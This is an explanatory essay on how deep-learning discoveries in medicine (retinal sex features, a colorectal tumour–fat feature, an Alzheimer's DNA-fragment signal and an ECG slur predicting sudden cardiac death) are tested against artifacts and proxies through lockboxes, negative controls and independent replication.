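In 2025, Gabriele Campanella and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on a model that predicts lung cancer mutations in EGFR, a gene for which targeted drugs exist. Its average AUROC was 0.847 on slides from the hospital where they developed it and 0.870 on slides from elsewhere. They then ran it on new patients as their slides arrived, without letting the scores affect treatment, and the AUROC was 0.890. They calculated that a hospital could use the model to avoid up to 43% of its rapid genetic tests without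 losing accuracy. These results make a site signature or leakage an unlikely explanation, but the model could still use features that are more common in non-smokers, who have EGFR mutations more often. Such a proxy matters less when the hospital confirms the result by sequencing the tumour's DNA.

Data from a randomised trial support a prostate cancer test. Daniel Spratt and colleagues, writing in *NEJM Evidence* in 2023, built a model that uses tumour slides and clinical data to predict which men would benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiotherapy. After finalising the model, they applied it to 1,594 men from an earlier trial that had assigned the hormone therapy at random. Among the 34% with a positive result, men who received hormone therapy developed distant metastases at about one third the rate of those who did not (hazard ratio 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.63). Among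 the others, the hazard ratio was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.43).

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than an AUROC for survival. A model that only recognised hospitals with sicker patients could predict metastases, but that would not make hormone therapy more effective in the men it flagged. The difference between the two groups was larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.01), although the confidence interval for the men with a negative result includes a moderate benefit. Like the trial of ECG warnings, this one can't show which features of the slides the model uses, or how much of the prediction comes from the clinical data.

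## Opening the model to see which feature it uses

Researchers also examine the model itself, because trials and stratified testing can't identify the feature behind a score. This can expose a shortcut or produce a claim that others can check, such as "men's retinas have more branching vessels".

### What heat maps show

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. In the simplest version, a program calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The results for single pixels are noisy, so *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* averages them over eight copies of each image with random noise added. Another method, Grad-CAM, does the calculation in one of the network's last layers, where each number covers a larger area of the image. *A panoramic perspective*,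 a 2026 review of AI for diabetic eye disease, describes Grad-CAM and its variants as the mainstream tools for explaining models that read eye images.

A heat map shows where the useful information is, but not what it is. When Poplin and colleagues' network predicted sex from retinal photographs, heat maps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of the images examined and the blood vessels in 71%. The network could have used the disc's size, brightness or sharpness of edge, the colour of the tissue around it, or the way a camera records a bright spot. Any of these could produce the same map. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features used to predict sex as elusive, even with heat maps.

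### Sex differences in the retina

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used heat maps only to form hypotheses, which they then tested on new photographs. They first trained and tested a network to predict sex from 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, some from a public collection and some from a hospital in Vancouver. Leaving out diseased eyes kept the network from using diseases that are more common in one sex. Its AUROC on held-out photographs was 0.66 for the public collection and 0.73 for the hospital. A copy trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

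The researchers then looked at heat maps and at photographs that a program had altered step by step to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick tubes that resembled blood vessels, and their optic discs became more prominent, with sharper edges. The team used these pictures to list 14 measurable differences, such as more vessel branches in men or a darker ring around the optic disc.

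They measured all 14 in 100 photographs that were not used in training. Nine differed significantly between the sexes in the expected direction. They then measured those nine in another 400 photographs, correcting for the number of tests, and five differed again. The table shows these five and one that failed.

| Feature in men compared with women | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | Approximate AUROC of this feature alone |
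|---|---|---|---|
| More nodes (points where vessels meet or end) | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| More of the upper outer retina covered by vessels | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Larger optic disc (not confirmed) | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

The effect size is the difference between the male and female averages divided by the spread within each sex. In the 400 photographs, for example, men averaged 349 nodes and women 333, but individuals typically differed from the average for their sex by about 55. The last column converts the effect sizes from the 400 photographs into AUROCs, assuming the measurements for men and women follow bell curves of equal width.

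All the effects shrank in the larger set, as usually happens when researchers keep only the significant results from a small sample, because only differences that happen to look large can pass. The screening may also have discarded real differences. A true effect of 0.25 would pass a test on 100 photographs only about one time in three, so the sharper disc edge, which failed at that stage, could still be a small real difference.

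Two of the five confirmed features only just passed, with adjusted p-values of 0.045 and 0.048. The tests also treated the 400 photographs as separate observations, although they came from 297 people. The darker ring has better support, because a Japanese team had already found lighter tissue around the disc in women, according to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*.

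That team chose its measurements using clinical knowledge, without a model. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, a combination of these measurements identified the sex of 112 young adults with 77.9% accuracy. That is only about 10 percentage points better than calling everyone male, which would have been right 68% of the time because 76 of the 112 were men.

Even if Delavari and colleagues' five features were unrelated to one another, combining them would give an AUROC of only about 0.65. The combination would probably do worse, because the numbers of nodes and branches and the total length all describe the same network of vessels. The features could therefore account for some of the model's 0.73 on the hospital's photographs, but for much less of the 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues' network reached. An earlier version of the study, *Artificial intelligence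 as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), reports that Delavari and colleagues' best model, a more complex network, scored 0.785 on the hospital's photographs. They chose to explain a simpler one because its pictures were easier to understand.

The measurements show that men's and women's eyes differ in these five features, but they don't prove that the network uses them. A more direct test would be to lighten the ring around the disc in photographs of men, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the score for "male" falls.

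Finally, the researchers tested whether people could learn the features. They showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and asked them to pick the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, which is about chance. After about 15 minutes of training, their accuracy rose to 65.9%. This percentage is directly comparable to an AUROC, so they did about as well as the network did on the public photographs.

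The effect size for this improvement was 2.63, because the gain of 14 percentage points was large relative to the differences between ophthalmologists, who all had similar scores. Despite the large effect size, they still got one pair in three wrong, so they couldn't reliably tell men's eyes from women's.

Thirty-one people with no experience of retinal photographs improved just as much, to 66.2%. The ophthalmologists' experience apparently gave them no advantage, so discovering the features may have been harder than seeing them. But the training included both a presentation about the features and 50 practice pairs with the right answers. Nobody received only the practice pairs, so the participants may also have learned other differences from them.

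### Tumour cells next to fat

Measuring features one by one is harder on tumour slides because they contain more patterns than anyone could list in advance. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) had a program sort the patterns first. They built a model from 3,652 cases from Graz in Austria to predict whether people with stage II or III colorectal cancer will die of it. Its AUROC for death within five years was 0.70 in 1,239 held-out patients and 0.69 in 738 more recent patients from the same archive. Nine known features, such as tumour stage and grade, explained only 18% of the variation in the model's scores.

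To explain more of it, the researchers cut the slides into small patches and sorted them into 200 groups, using a separate network that judges how similar two images look. They then calculated how much of each patient's tumour belonged to each group. These amounts explained 73% of the variation in the survival model's scores in the first set of patients and 80% in the second. Ten of the groups alone explained about 60%.

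Three pathologists described sample patches from these ten groups. They described one group as out-of-focus regions, mostly of low-grade tumour. Patients with more of these regions had a lower predicted risk in the first set of patients, but the link was not significant in the second. The blur itself may have lowered the scores, or the blurred patches may have come from less dangerous tumours. Inspecting patches in this way can reveal possible artifacts as well as biology.

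The group of patches with the highest predicted risk showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, which Wulczyn and colleagues called the tumour adipose feature. The group's average risk score was 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next group. The amount of this feature in a patient's slides predicted death within five years almost as well as the whole model did, with an AUROC of 0.66 in the first set and 0.68 in the second.

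Because there is fat outside the muscular wall of the bowel, this feature could have been a proxy for how deeply the tumour had grown, which pathologists already record. But it still predicted survival among patients whose tumours were in the same depth category.

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested the feature on 258 patients in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists learned to recognize the feature from examples and looked for it without knowing the patients' outcomes. They used glass slides and ordinary microscopes, so a scanner's grain or file compression could not have affected their scores. In 90% of cases, they agreed on whether the feature was widespread.

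The researchers decided in advance to count the feature as present if it was widespread or appeared in several places. Patients with it had 1.55 times the mortality of other patients at the same stage (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). For deaths from the cancer, the ratio was 1.86, but there were only 36 such deaths and the interval ran from 0.95 to 3.62. The increase in mortality came from patients in whom the feature was widespread, who had 1.87 times the mortality of patients without it. Patients who had it in several places but not widely had the same mortality as patients without it.

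Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes this as the first demonstration, to the company's knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. But around the same time, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had noticed a very similar feature without a model. They looked for places at the tumour's edge where cancer cells touch fat cells, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between.

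Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, compared the two features. They saw direct contact in all 25 patches most typical of the machine-found feature, in 117 of the 175 patches they reviewed overall, and in none of 125 patches without the feature. Of 138 tumours without direct contact, about a third still had tumour cells near fat, but patients with these tumours did no worse than the others. Direct contact may therefore be what matters, although a moderate effect of nearness alone could easily go undetected in a group of this size.

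Direct contact has much more evidence behind it. In *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026) combined seven groups totalling 5,932 patients. Patients with direct contact died of colorectal cancer at 1.77 times the rate of those without it (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01), after adjustment for factors such as stage and grade. All the studies looked back at existing cases, and two of the paper's four authors helped develop the marker. Still, German pathologists found nearly the same pattern by eye, which an artifact in the Austrian slides can't explain.

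The reason for the link is still unclear. Tumour cells may use fatty acids from the fat cells, and higher activity of two genes that handle fatty acids seems to be associated with worse survival. Contact with fat may instead just be a sign that the tumour provokes little defence from the surrounding tissue. A pathologist can use the feature to estimate risk without knowing which explanation is right, but a drug that blocks the uptake of fatty acids would probably help only if the first one is.

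### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Other methods examine the numbers inside a network. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, and the last of these lists determines the prediction. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a known property from one of the lists. If the probe succeeds, the list contains information about that property. The study that estimated patients' ages from the internal features of a chest X-ray network used a probe. As in that study, a probe's success doesn't show that the network's prediction depends on the property.

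A probe can also find only the properties researchers think to test for, whereas a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of candidates. It is a second network that converts the model's internal numbers into a much longer list, whose entries researchers call features, and then reconstructs the original numbers from that list. Training allows only a few features to be active for each input, so 1,000 numbers might become 10,000 features with only 30 active at a time. With so few active, each feature often corresponds to one recognisable property, which researchers try to identify from the inputs that activate it most strongly.

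To find out which features matter for a prediction, researchers calculate how much a slight change in each feature would change the prediction. Heat maps use the same calculation on pixels, but applying it to features can identify a property such as length instead of a place in an image.

### An Alzheimer's signal in blood

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes applying both methods to Pleiades, a foundation model from the biology company Prima Mente. Pleiades learned from DNA sequences and from methylation, the pattern of small chemical tags on DNA that helps control genes. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and Prima Mente had trained a classifier that used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from these fragments. The classifier's training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of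 whom had the disease. The two groups were similar in age and sex.

Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so Goodfire expected methylation to be the main signal. Probes could recover both the methylation and the length of a fragment from Pleiades' internal numbers. But nine features from a sparse autoencoder accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

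They then checked whether length would work without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures, such as the median length, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They drew 100 random samples from the training group, allowing the same person to appear more than once in a sample, and kept the 11 candidates that were selected in at least 90 samples. They combined these in a logistic regression and tested it on 25 people from another cohort. They used the same method to build models from methylation and from the types of cell that released the DNA.

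| Information used | AUROC in 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Type of cell | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

If about half of the 25 had Alzheimer's, a model with no information would reach an AUROC of 0.78 roughly once in 100 tests, so chance is not the most likely explanation. But the true AUROC could be anywhere from barely useful to excellent. The intervals for length and methylation overlap so much that we can't tell from this test which works better.

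Fragment length has a plausible biological link to Alzheimer's. In a cell, DNA winds around spools of protein. When the cell dies, enzymes tend to cut the DNA between the spools, so many fragments are about 167 DNA letters long, enough to wrap around one spool and reach the next. If Alzheimer's changes which cells die or how they pack their DNA, it could also change fragment lengths.

But how staff handle the blood can also change the lengths. If a tube stands too long before a laboratory separates the cells from the liquid, white blood cells break down and release long pieces of DNA. Enzymes can also keep cutting the existing fragments. As with blood proteins, a difference in waiting times between patients and healthy volunteers could look like a sign of disease.

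Goodfire's results give some reasons to doubt this explanation. The 25 people in the test came from a second cohort, and staff may have collected and sequenced its samples differently, so a peculiarity of the first cohort would not necessarily have carried over. However, both cohorts could share the same difference in how staff handled patients' and volunteers' blood. Goodfire also ranked the regions within each person instead of using the raw lengths. This removes any change that affects all regions equally, but DNA from broken white blood cells could affect some regions more than others.

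The final classifier had an AUROC of 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it doesn't detect brain disease in general. This is weaker evidence about blood handling, because the Parkinson's samples may not have had the same delays. Using 100 random samples to choose the features doesn't rule out an effect of handling either, since they all came from the same 81 people and would all contain any difference in handling. A better test would be to draw several tubes of blood from each person, leave the tubes standing for different lengths of time, and see whether the 11 features change.

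Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability can show which features drive a prediction, but not whether those features reflect the disease or an artifact of data collection. It says validation in larger cohorts is underway. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that a clinical study at 15 UK sites is using Pleiades. It also reports an 89% success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, but that figure is for Pleiades, not the 11 length features, so it doesn't show whether fragment length reflects the disease or an artifact.

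### People name what they already know

Someone also has to put the feature into words, and people tend to recognise what they already know. The breast cancer study mentioned above tested six concepts that specialist pathologists had proposed, including tumour grade and the presence of immune cells, and found associations that pathologists already knew. The method could not have found a concept missing from the list. L'Imperio and colleagues note that attempts to interpret models often identify established concepts.

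Delavari and colleagues' hypotheses all concerned structures that eye doctors routinely examine. For the macula, the central part of the retina, they listed only its blood vessels, although earlier studies had suggested that the macula differs between the sexes. They acknowledge that forming the hypotheses was subjective. If a network had relied on a faint camera artifact that was strongest around the bright optic disc, an eye doctor looking at the heat map would probably have described the disc rather than the artifact.

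Sorting the images into groups before naming the groups reduces this problem. *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that the model first found the tumour fat feature as an image pattern, and people interpreted it afterwards. But the name can still be inexact, since "next to fat" covers both direct contact and closeness. All 200 groups of patches together also left 20% to 27% of the variation in the survival model's scores unexplained.

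Researchers can also show people examples instead of descriptions, as they have done with generated ECG waveforms and with chess positions for grandmasters. The ophthalmologists who practised on pairs of retinas may also have learned to use differences that nobody had named.

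## Several tests of one finding, the ECG signal for sudden cardiac death

Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict from an ordinary ECG who would die suddenly within a year. Their study, *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning*, used generated ECG waveforms and most of the other kinds of evidence described so far. *Nature* published it in June 2026 with the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies.

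Sudden cardiac death usually happens when the heart falls into a fast, disordered rhythm and stops pumping. An implanted defibrillator can detect the rhythm and end it with a shock. Doctors choose patients for the device mainly by their ejection fraction, which is measured with an ultrasound scan, but many people who die suddenly had a normal ejection fraction or were never scanned. Many other people get a defibrillator they don't need. According to *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform* (Obermeyer, 2025), two-thirds of the devices never fire.

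### The data and the main result

The researchers linked more than 440,000 ECGs from a Swedish region to death certificates. Only about 0.5% of the ECGs came from patients who died suddenly within a year, so they trained the network on three related tasks to get more out of the data. According to the Code & Cure podcast episode *How Deep Learning Finds Hidden Clues In A Standard EKG*, the network had to predict sudden death among all patients, tell sudden deaths from other deaths among people who died within a year, and recognise a low ejection fraction among people who had had a scan.

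Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) gives the published results. The model flagged 2.2% of the sample as high-risk, and this group's rate of sudden death was 7.0% a year. Patients with a low ejection fraction made up 1.9% of the sample, and their rate was 4.6% a year. Only 13.9% of the patients the model flagged had a known low ejection fraction.

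In the version under review, more than half of the flagged ECGs came from patients with no recorded ejection fraction, so the ultrasound scan had not necessarily missed the other 86.1%. A fairer comparison uses only patients with normal scans. Among them, those the model flagged had a sudden death rate of 6.4%, still higher than the rate for people with a low ejection fraction.

The model also misses most sudden deaths. In the version under review, the group it flagged included 20.4% of them, compared with 18.1% for the group with a low ejection fraction.

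### The lockbox

Before building the model, the team randomly assigned 30% of the Swedish patients to training, 30% to testing during development, and 40% to a lockbox, a set of data that nobody on the team looks at until the model is frozen. The reviewers first saw results from the development test group. Because the researchers had worked with those patients' data throughout, they could have made choices that happened to suit that group.

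In their cover letter, the researchers promised that if the paper moved forward, they would retrain the model on the first 60%, freeze it and test it on the lockbox. They said they would understand if the result led the journal to reconsider.

| Result | Version under review | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for sudden death, Sweden | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| AUROC for sudden death, Taiwan | 0.769 | 0.767 |
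| AUROC for dangerous rhythms, US | 0.792 | 0.822 |
| Share of the Swedish sample flagged | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Annual sudden death rate in the flagged group | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Annual sudden death rate with a low ejection fraction | 4.4% | 4.6% |

The Swedish AUROC went up instead of down, perhaps because the final model was trained on twice as many patients. The rise makes it very unlikely that overfitting or lucky choices explain the result. The team also kept all of a patient's ECGs in the same group, so the model could not score well by recognising people it had seen in training, the way the genetic test for autism did. However, the lockbox patients came from the same region as the others, and the same health service recorded their ECGs, so the lockbox, like any held-out part of a dataset, can't expose an artifact that affects the whole dataset.

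The results also depend on fewer people than there were ECGs. A table in the replies lists 538 ECGs that preceded a sudden death, from only 112 patients. The rates are per ECG, so a person who had ten ECGs in the year before dying counts ten times.

### Other countries and other definitions of the outcome

The researchers tested the model in Taiwan and the US without retraining it, but neither dataset recorded the outcome the way the Swedish one did. The Taiwanese data covered emergency patients at one hospital, fewer than 100 of whom later had a cardiac arrest, and experts had investigated each case in detail. In the US data, the outcome was a recorded episode of ventricular tachycardia or ventricular fibrillation, the rhythms that lead to sudden death.

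One reviewer called these comparisons "forced" and suggested moving them to the supplement or dropping them. The researchers kept them in the main text because no single definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect. They said some cardiologists distrusted death certificates and found the Taiwanese case reviews more convincing, while those who implant defibrillators cared most about the rhythms.

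The researchers reasonably argue that a model that had only learned how Swedish doctors fill in death certificates should do badly at predicting heart rhythms in American hospitals. But a model that recognised people with known heart disease could do well in both places, because these people have dangerous rhythms more often and doctors monitor them more closely.

The same reviewer noticed that the model predicted dangerous rhythms better in the US (AUROC 0.792) than in Sweden (0.743), where it had been trained. The researchers had attributed this to the higher rate of such rhythms in the US, but agreed that the rate alone should not change an AUROC. They then offered two other explanations. Risk varies more among the US patients, which makes them easier to rank, and American hospitals earn more when they document these rhythms, so they probably miss fewer of them. Both explanations are plausible,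 but the team could not find out how often Swedish doctors had looked for the rhythms.

Another reviewer asked how a new hospital would choose a cut-off. The researchers applied the Swedish cut-off, a predicted risk of 4.0%, to the US patients. It flagged 22.6% of their ECGs, compared with 1.8% in Sweden. The researchers think this is because the US patients were sicker. Recorded dangerous rhythms were about four times as common in the US patients (3.8% against 0.9%), which supports this, although better recording in the US would also widen that gap. Different ECG machines could have raised the scores too. In any case, a US hospital could hardly treat more than a fifth of its patients as candidates for a defibrillator, so it would need its own cut-off.

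### A weak heart or general illness

The model had learned to recognise a low ejection fraction, so it could have been using a weak heart as a proxy. The researchers therefore reported results separately for patients with low and normal ejection fractions, and the AUROC was 0.74 in each group. This is lower than the overall 0.837 but far above chance, so the model must use something besides the ejection fraction.

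A model may also use general illness as a proxy. The ECG score that reduced deaths in the Taiwanese trial also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis. Obermeyer and colleagues checked for this with a negative control, which they call a placebo test, by measuring how well their model predicted deaths that did not come from a dangerous rhythm. The AUROC was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.66), significantly lower than for deaths from dangerous rhythms. The comparison was presumably made in the Taiwanese data, where the AUROC for deaths from dangerous rhythms was 0.769.

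If the model relied mainly on age or frailty, it should have predicted both kinds of death. The result is therefore good evidence against those proxies as the main explanation, though they may still contribute a little, given the 0.59. The result doesn't rule out a proxy specific to dangerous rhythms, such as a scar from an old heart attack.

A reviewer pointed out that among the Swedish patients with the highest scores, sudden deaths rose more steeply than recorded dangerous rhythms. If many of the additional deaths had causes other than these rhythms, a defibrillator would not have prevented them. The researchers replied that the most dangerous rhythms may kill people before anyone can record them. In a simulation, they reproduced the pattern by assuming that doctors detected about 10% fewer rhythms in the riskiest tenth of patients. This shows that missed rhythms could explain the pattern,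 but not that they do. The researchers added both possible explanations to the paper.

### Patients who already had defibrillators

If the flagged patients are at risk from rhythms that a defibrillator can stop, sudden death should be less common among those who have the device. The researchers compared patients with and without a defibrillator in both the flagged and unflagged groups.

Suppose the rate of sudden death is 1.0% among unflagged patients without a defibrillator, 1.5% among unflagged patients with one, and 7.0% among flagged patients without one. The rate among unflagged patients is 0.5 percentage points higher with the device, so we would expect 7.5% among flagged patients who have it. If the actual rate is 3.4%, it is 55% lower than expected. The published study found a similar difference, 54.4% fewer sudden deaths than expected. The version under review had used a different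 outcome, deaths from all causes, and estimated a 60.3% reduction.

In this example, defibrillators seem to make sudden death more likely among unflagged patients. The real data showed the same thing, and a reviewer wrote that it made them doubt the method. The researchers explained that doctors give defibrillators to people they already consider at risk. This confounding hides the device's benefit in the unflagged group.

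The calculation works only if doctors choose patients in a similar way in both groups, and they may not. Among flagged patients, for example, doctors may avoid operating on the frailest, so those with a defibrillator might have lived longer even without it. As a check, the researchers applied their method to patients with a low ejection fraction and got an estimate close to the benefit found in randomised trials. That is encouraging, but the confounding could be different in people with a normal ejection fraction. Guidelines recommend defibrillators for many patients with a low ejection fraction, whereas people with a normal one usually get a defibrillator for other reasons, such as surviving an earlier cardiac arrest. Patient Care Online reports that the researchers call for randomised trials.

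### Turning a low-risk ECG into a high-risk one

These tests don't show which feature of the ECG the model uses. A heat map could have highlighted part of the tracing, but it would not have shown how that part differs in people at risk, so the team built a second, generative model that could draw the difference.

Code & Cure describes it as a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each heartbeat into a short list of numbers and redraw the heartbeat from that list. Small changes to the numbers produce a slightly different but still realistic heartbeat. The researchers started with a real low-risk ECG and used the first model to find which changes would raise its risk score. They made a small change, redrew the heartbeat, scored it again and repeated this many times. The resulting sequence shows a low-risk heartbeat gradually becoming a high-risk one.

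Cardiologists already knew some of the changes. The heart's overall electrical direction shifted to the left, and the main spike grew less than it should from one chest electrode to the next. The researchers had not given either model information about these signs, so their appearance is some evidence that the method can identify real features.

The new sign appeared in lead aVL. An ECG has 12 leads, which show the same heartbeat from different angles, and aVL shows it from the direction of the left shoulder. The main spike in each heartbeat appears as electricity spreads through the heart's pumping chambers. In a normal aVL tracing, this spike rises, drops below the baseline and then returns to it. In the high-risk version, it came down more slowly and never went below the baseline. The researchers repeated the experiment several times, and the change was consistently most visible in aVL.

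This method can find only features that the second model can draw. If that model draws one heartbeat at a time, the method will miss anything that develops over several beats, such as an irregular rhythm.

### How much of the prediction the slur explains

The researchers looked for the slur in real ECGs by measuring how steeply the line moves during the spike and how abruptly that steepness changes. Both values are lower in slurred waves.

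A reviewer pointed out that the missing dip in aVL also occurs with a known conduction problem that shifts the heart's electrical direction to the left. The researchers had already adjusted for electrical direction, heart rate, the width of the spike and other standard measurements, and they then reported the result for electrical direction alongside those for the slur. When steepness in aVL was one standard deviation lower, the risk of sudden death within a year was about 0.10 percentage points higher, compared with an average risk of 0.5%. A similar difference in electrical direction was associated with an increase of about 0.08 points. The slur therefore seems to add information to the known sign. However, after adjustment, the second measure in aVL had no significant link with sudden death, though both measures were linked to dangerous rhythms.

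On their own, the two measures predict little. The table uses figures from the version under review.

| Information used | AUROC | Sudden deaths within a year in the highest-scoring 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness in aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Change in steepness in aVL | 0.58 | 1.6% |
| A network trained only on aVL | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| A network trained only on V6, a chest lead | 0.82 | 3.7% |
| The full model, with all 12 leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |

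A network given only aVL does much better than the two measures of the slur, so even that lead must contain much information that the measures don't capture. This may include other known signs and features nobody has described. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are a simple proxy for only part of what the model uses. They present the slur as a source of hypotheses about the heart, not as a replacement for the model. DAIC's *AI Captures Electrocardiogram Patterns That Could Signal a Future Sudden Cardiac Arrest* (2024) describes an earlier study by a different group, in which a model that used the whole ECG also did much better than one based on a few of its components.

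One reviewer was surprised that a single lead could matter so much and asked how well the others would do. The researchers trained a separate network on each lead. The AUROCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.82, and aVL was near the bottom at 0.79. After adjustment, steepness in the chest lead V5 was also more strongly linked to sudden death (0.17 percentage points) than steepness in aVL. The researchers wrote that this challenged their expectations. The change is easiest for people to see in aVL, but that lead contains little more of the signal than most of the others, and by some measures less.

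### What the slur might mean

The researchers suggest the signal comes from something affecting the whole heart muscle. Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* reports that MRI scans of some high-risk patients showed subtle, widespread scarring (fibrosis). Scars can break up the electrical signal as it crosses the muscle, which could slur the wave and set off a dangerous rhythm.

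The idea has some precedent, since the review *Ventricular Depolarization Abnormalities and Their Role in Cardiac Risk Stratification* describes several existing ways to assess scarring from the shape of the spike. But Obermeyer calls the link with fibrosis preliminary, and nobody has confirmed it with biopsies. Doctors also tend to order heart scans for people they already suspect of having heart disease, so scarring would be common in this group whatever their ECGs looked like. To test the idea, researchers could scan otherwise similar people with high and low scores, and have specialists read the scans without knowing the scores.

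The similar results across leads are weaker support for widespread scarring than they may seem. Six of the 12 leads, including aVL, are calculated from two independent measurements, so they partly repeat one another. A proxy such as age could also affect every lead.

The slur could be an artifact of the ECG machine's noise filter, which can round off sharp waves. If staff used stronger filters for sicker patients, slurred waves would become associated with death. The results for single leads count against this, because a filter should blunt the wave in every lead, yet steepness barely predicted sudden death in aVR, V2 and V3 (AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.54). Recording the same people with different filter settings would test this more directly.

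### Outside doubts and missing tests

Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose patients for defibrillators. Obermeyer also doesn't recommend using a high-risk ECG as the reason to implant one. He said that doctors "don't have to believe the AI at all" and could use the score to decide who needs further tests. This is a reasonable use for a model whose mechanism is unknown, but a false alarm would still worry patients and take up their time.

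Independent checks are difficult because the team has not released the trained model, which disappointed one reviewer. The researchers said they would prefer to share it but were unsure how European privacy law would apply. Their code and the Taiwanese data are public. Anyone with ECGs and records of later deaths can also test the slur, since its two measures are easy to calculate, but a successful test would provide little evidence about the rest of the model.

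The evidence so far also comes largely from people close to the study. Obermeyer co-founded the company that holds the US data, and he and another researcher on the study founded the non-profit that hosts the Taiwanese data. Changxin Lai, who praised the work in a commentary in *Nature*, had been one of its reviewers. These ties make replication by an unconnected team more valuable, though they aren't a sign of error. In November 2026, *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death* (Dockrill, 2026) still relied on the original team's results.

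UW Medicine's *AI models comb patient data to predict cardiac-arrest risk* (2026) describes another group's models, which use ECGs and health records. EMJ's *AI-Enhanced ECG Predicts Cardiac Arrest Risk* reports that 2.4% of people whose ECGs the group's model rated high-risk had a cardiac arrest within two years, compared with 0.5% of those rated low-risk. This supports the general claim that ECGs contain information about cardiac arrest, but it doesn't test the slur or the Swedish model.

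The next phase of the original study is under way in Sweden, Taiwan and the US, according to FOX LA's *AI may spot deadly heart risk in a routine ECG*. HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026) reports that clinicians will offer flagged patients a patch that monitors the heart continuously. The patches could show whether these patients have dangerous rhythms that doctors would otherwise miss. The results would be much more informative if some unflagged patients of the same age and sex also wore patches, because both groups would then be monitored equally closely.

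Two other tests would help identify the source of the signal. The first is to compare the model with a simple score based on age, sex and known heart disease, which would show how much the ECG adds, as a similar comparison did for retinal photographs. The replies to the reviewers break down the results by ejection fraction and recent heart attack, but not by age. The second is to record the same patients on machines from several manufacturers, which would show how much the scores depend on the equipment.

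Researchers would have to run a randomised trial to find out whether defibrillators help flagged patients who have a normal ejection fraction. If 7% of patients without the device died suddenly within a year and the device halved that rate, the trial would need roughly 1,300 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

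## Standards for accepting a discovered pattern

The ECG signal for sudden cardiac death held up in three countries and passed a negative control, but there is no agreed rule for when a pattern has passed enough tests. Philosophers of science have long studied a similar problem with microscopes and other instruments, which can create patterns that are not in the specimen.

### Agreement between instruments, and intervention

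In 1800, the anatomist Xavier Bichat banned microscopes from his laboratory. The lenses of the time blurred and coloured the image, and he complained that each observer saw something different. Microscopists were still debating in the 1860s whether certain globules, which turned out to be artifacts, belonged to living material. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, Ian Hacking explains why biologists now trust much of what they see through microscopes.

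Hacking's main example is the small dots, called dense bodies, that appear in blood platelets under an electron microscope. His mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the microscope created them. Skaer mounted slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. He then used fluorescent staining and photographed the same squares with a light microscope. The dots were in the same places, and within five minutes of seeing the pictures he knew he had been wrong. One instrument sends electrons through the specimen and the other records light from the stain. Hacking writes that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two such different processes produced the same false dots, so one could conclude that the dots were real without knowing what they were.

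To apply this test to a model's discovery, researchers measure the same patients with an instrument that works differently and check whether the pattern still appears. Pathologists did something close to this when they found the tumour fat feature with ordinary microscopes instead of a scanner. Agreement between two networks of different designs trained on the same scans doesn't meet this test, because both depend on the same scanner.

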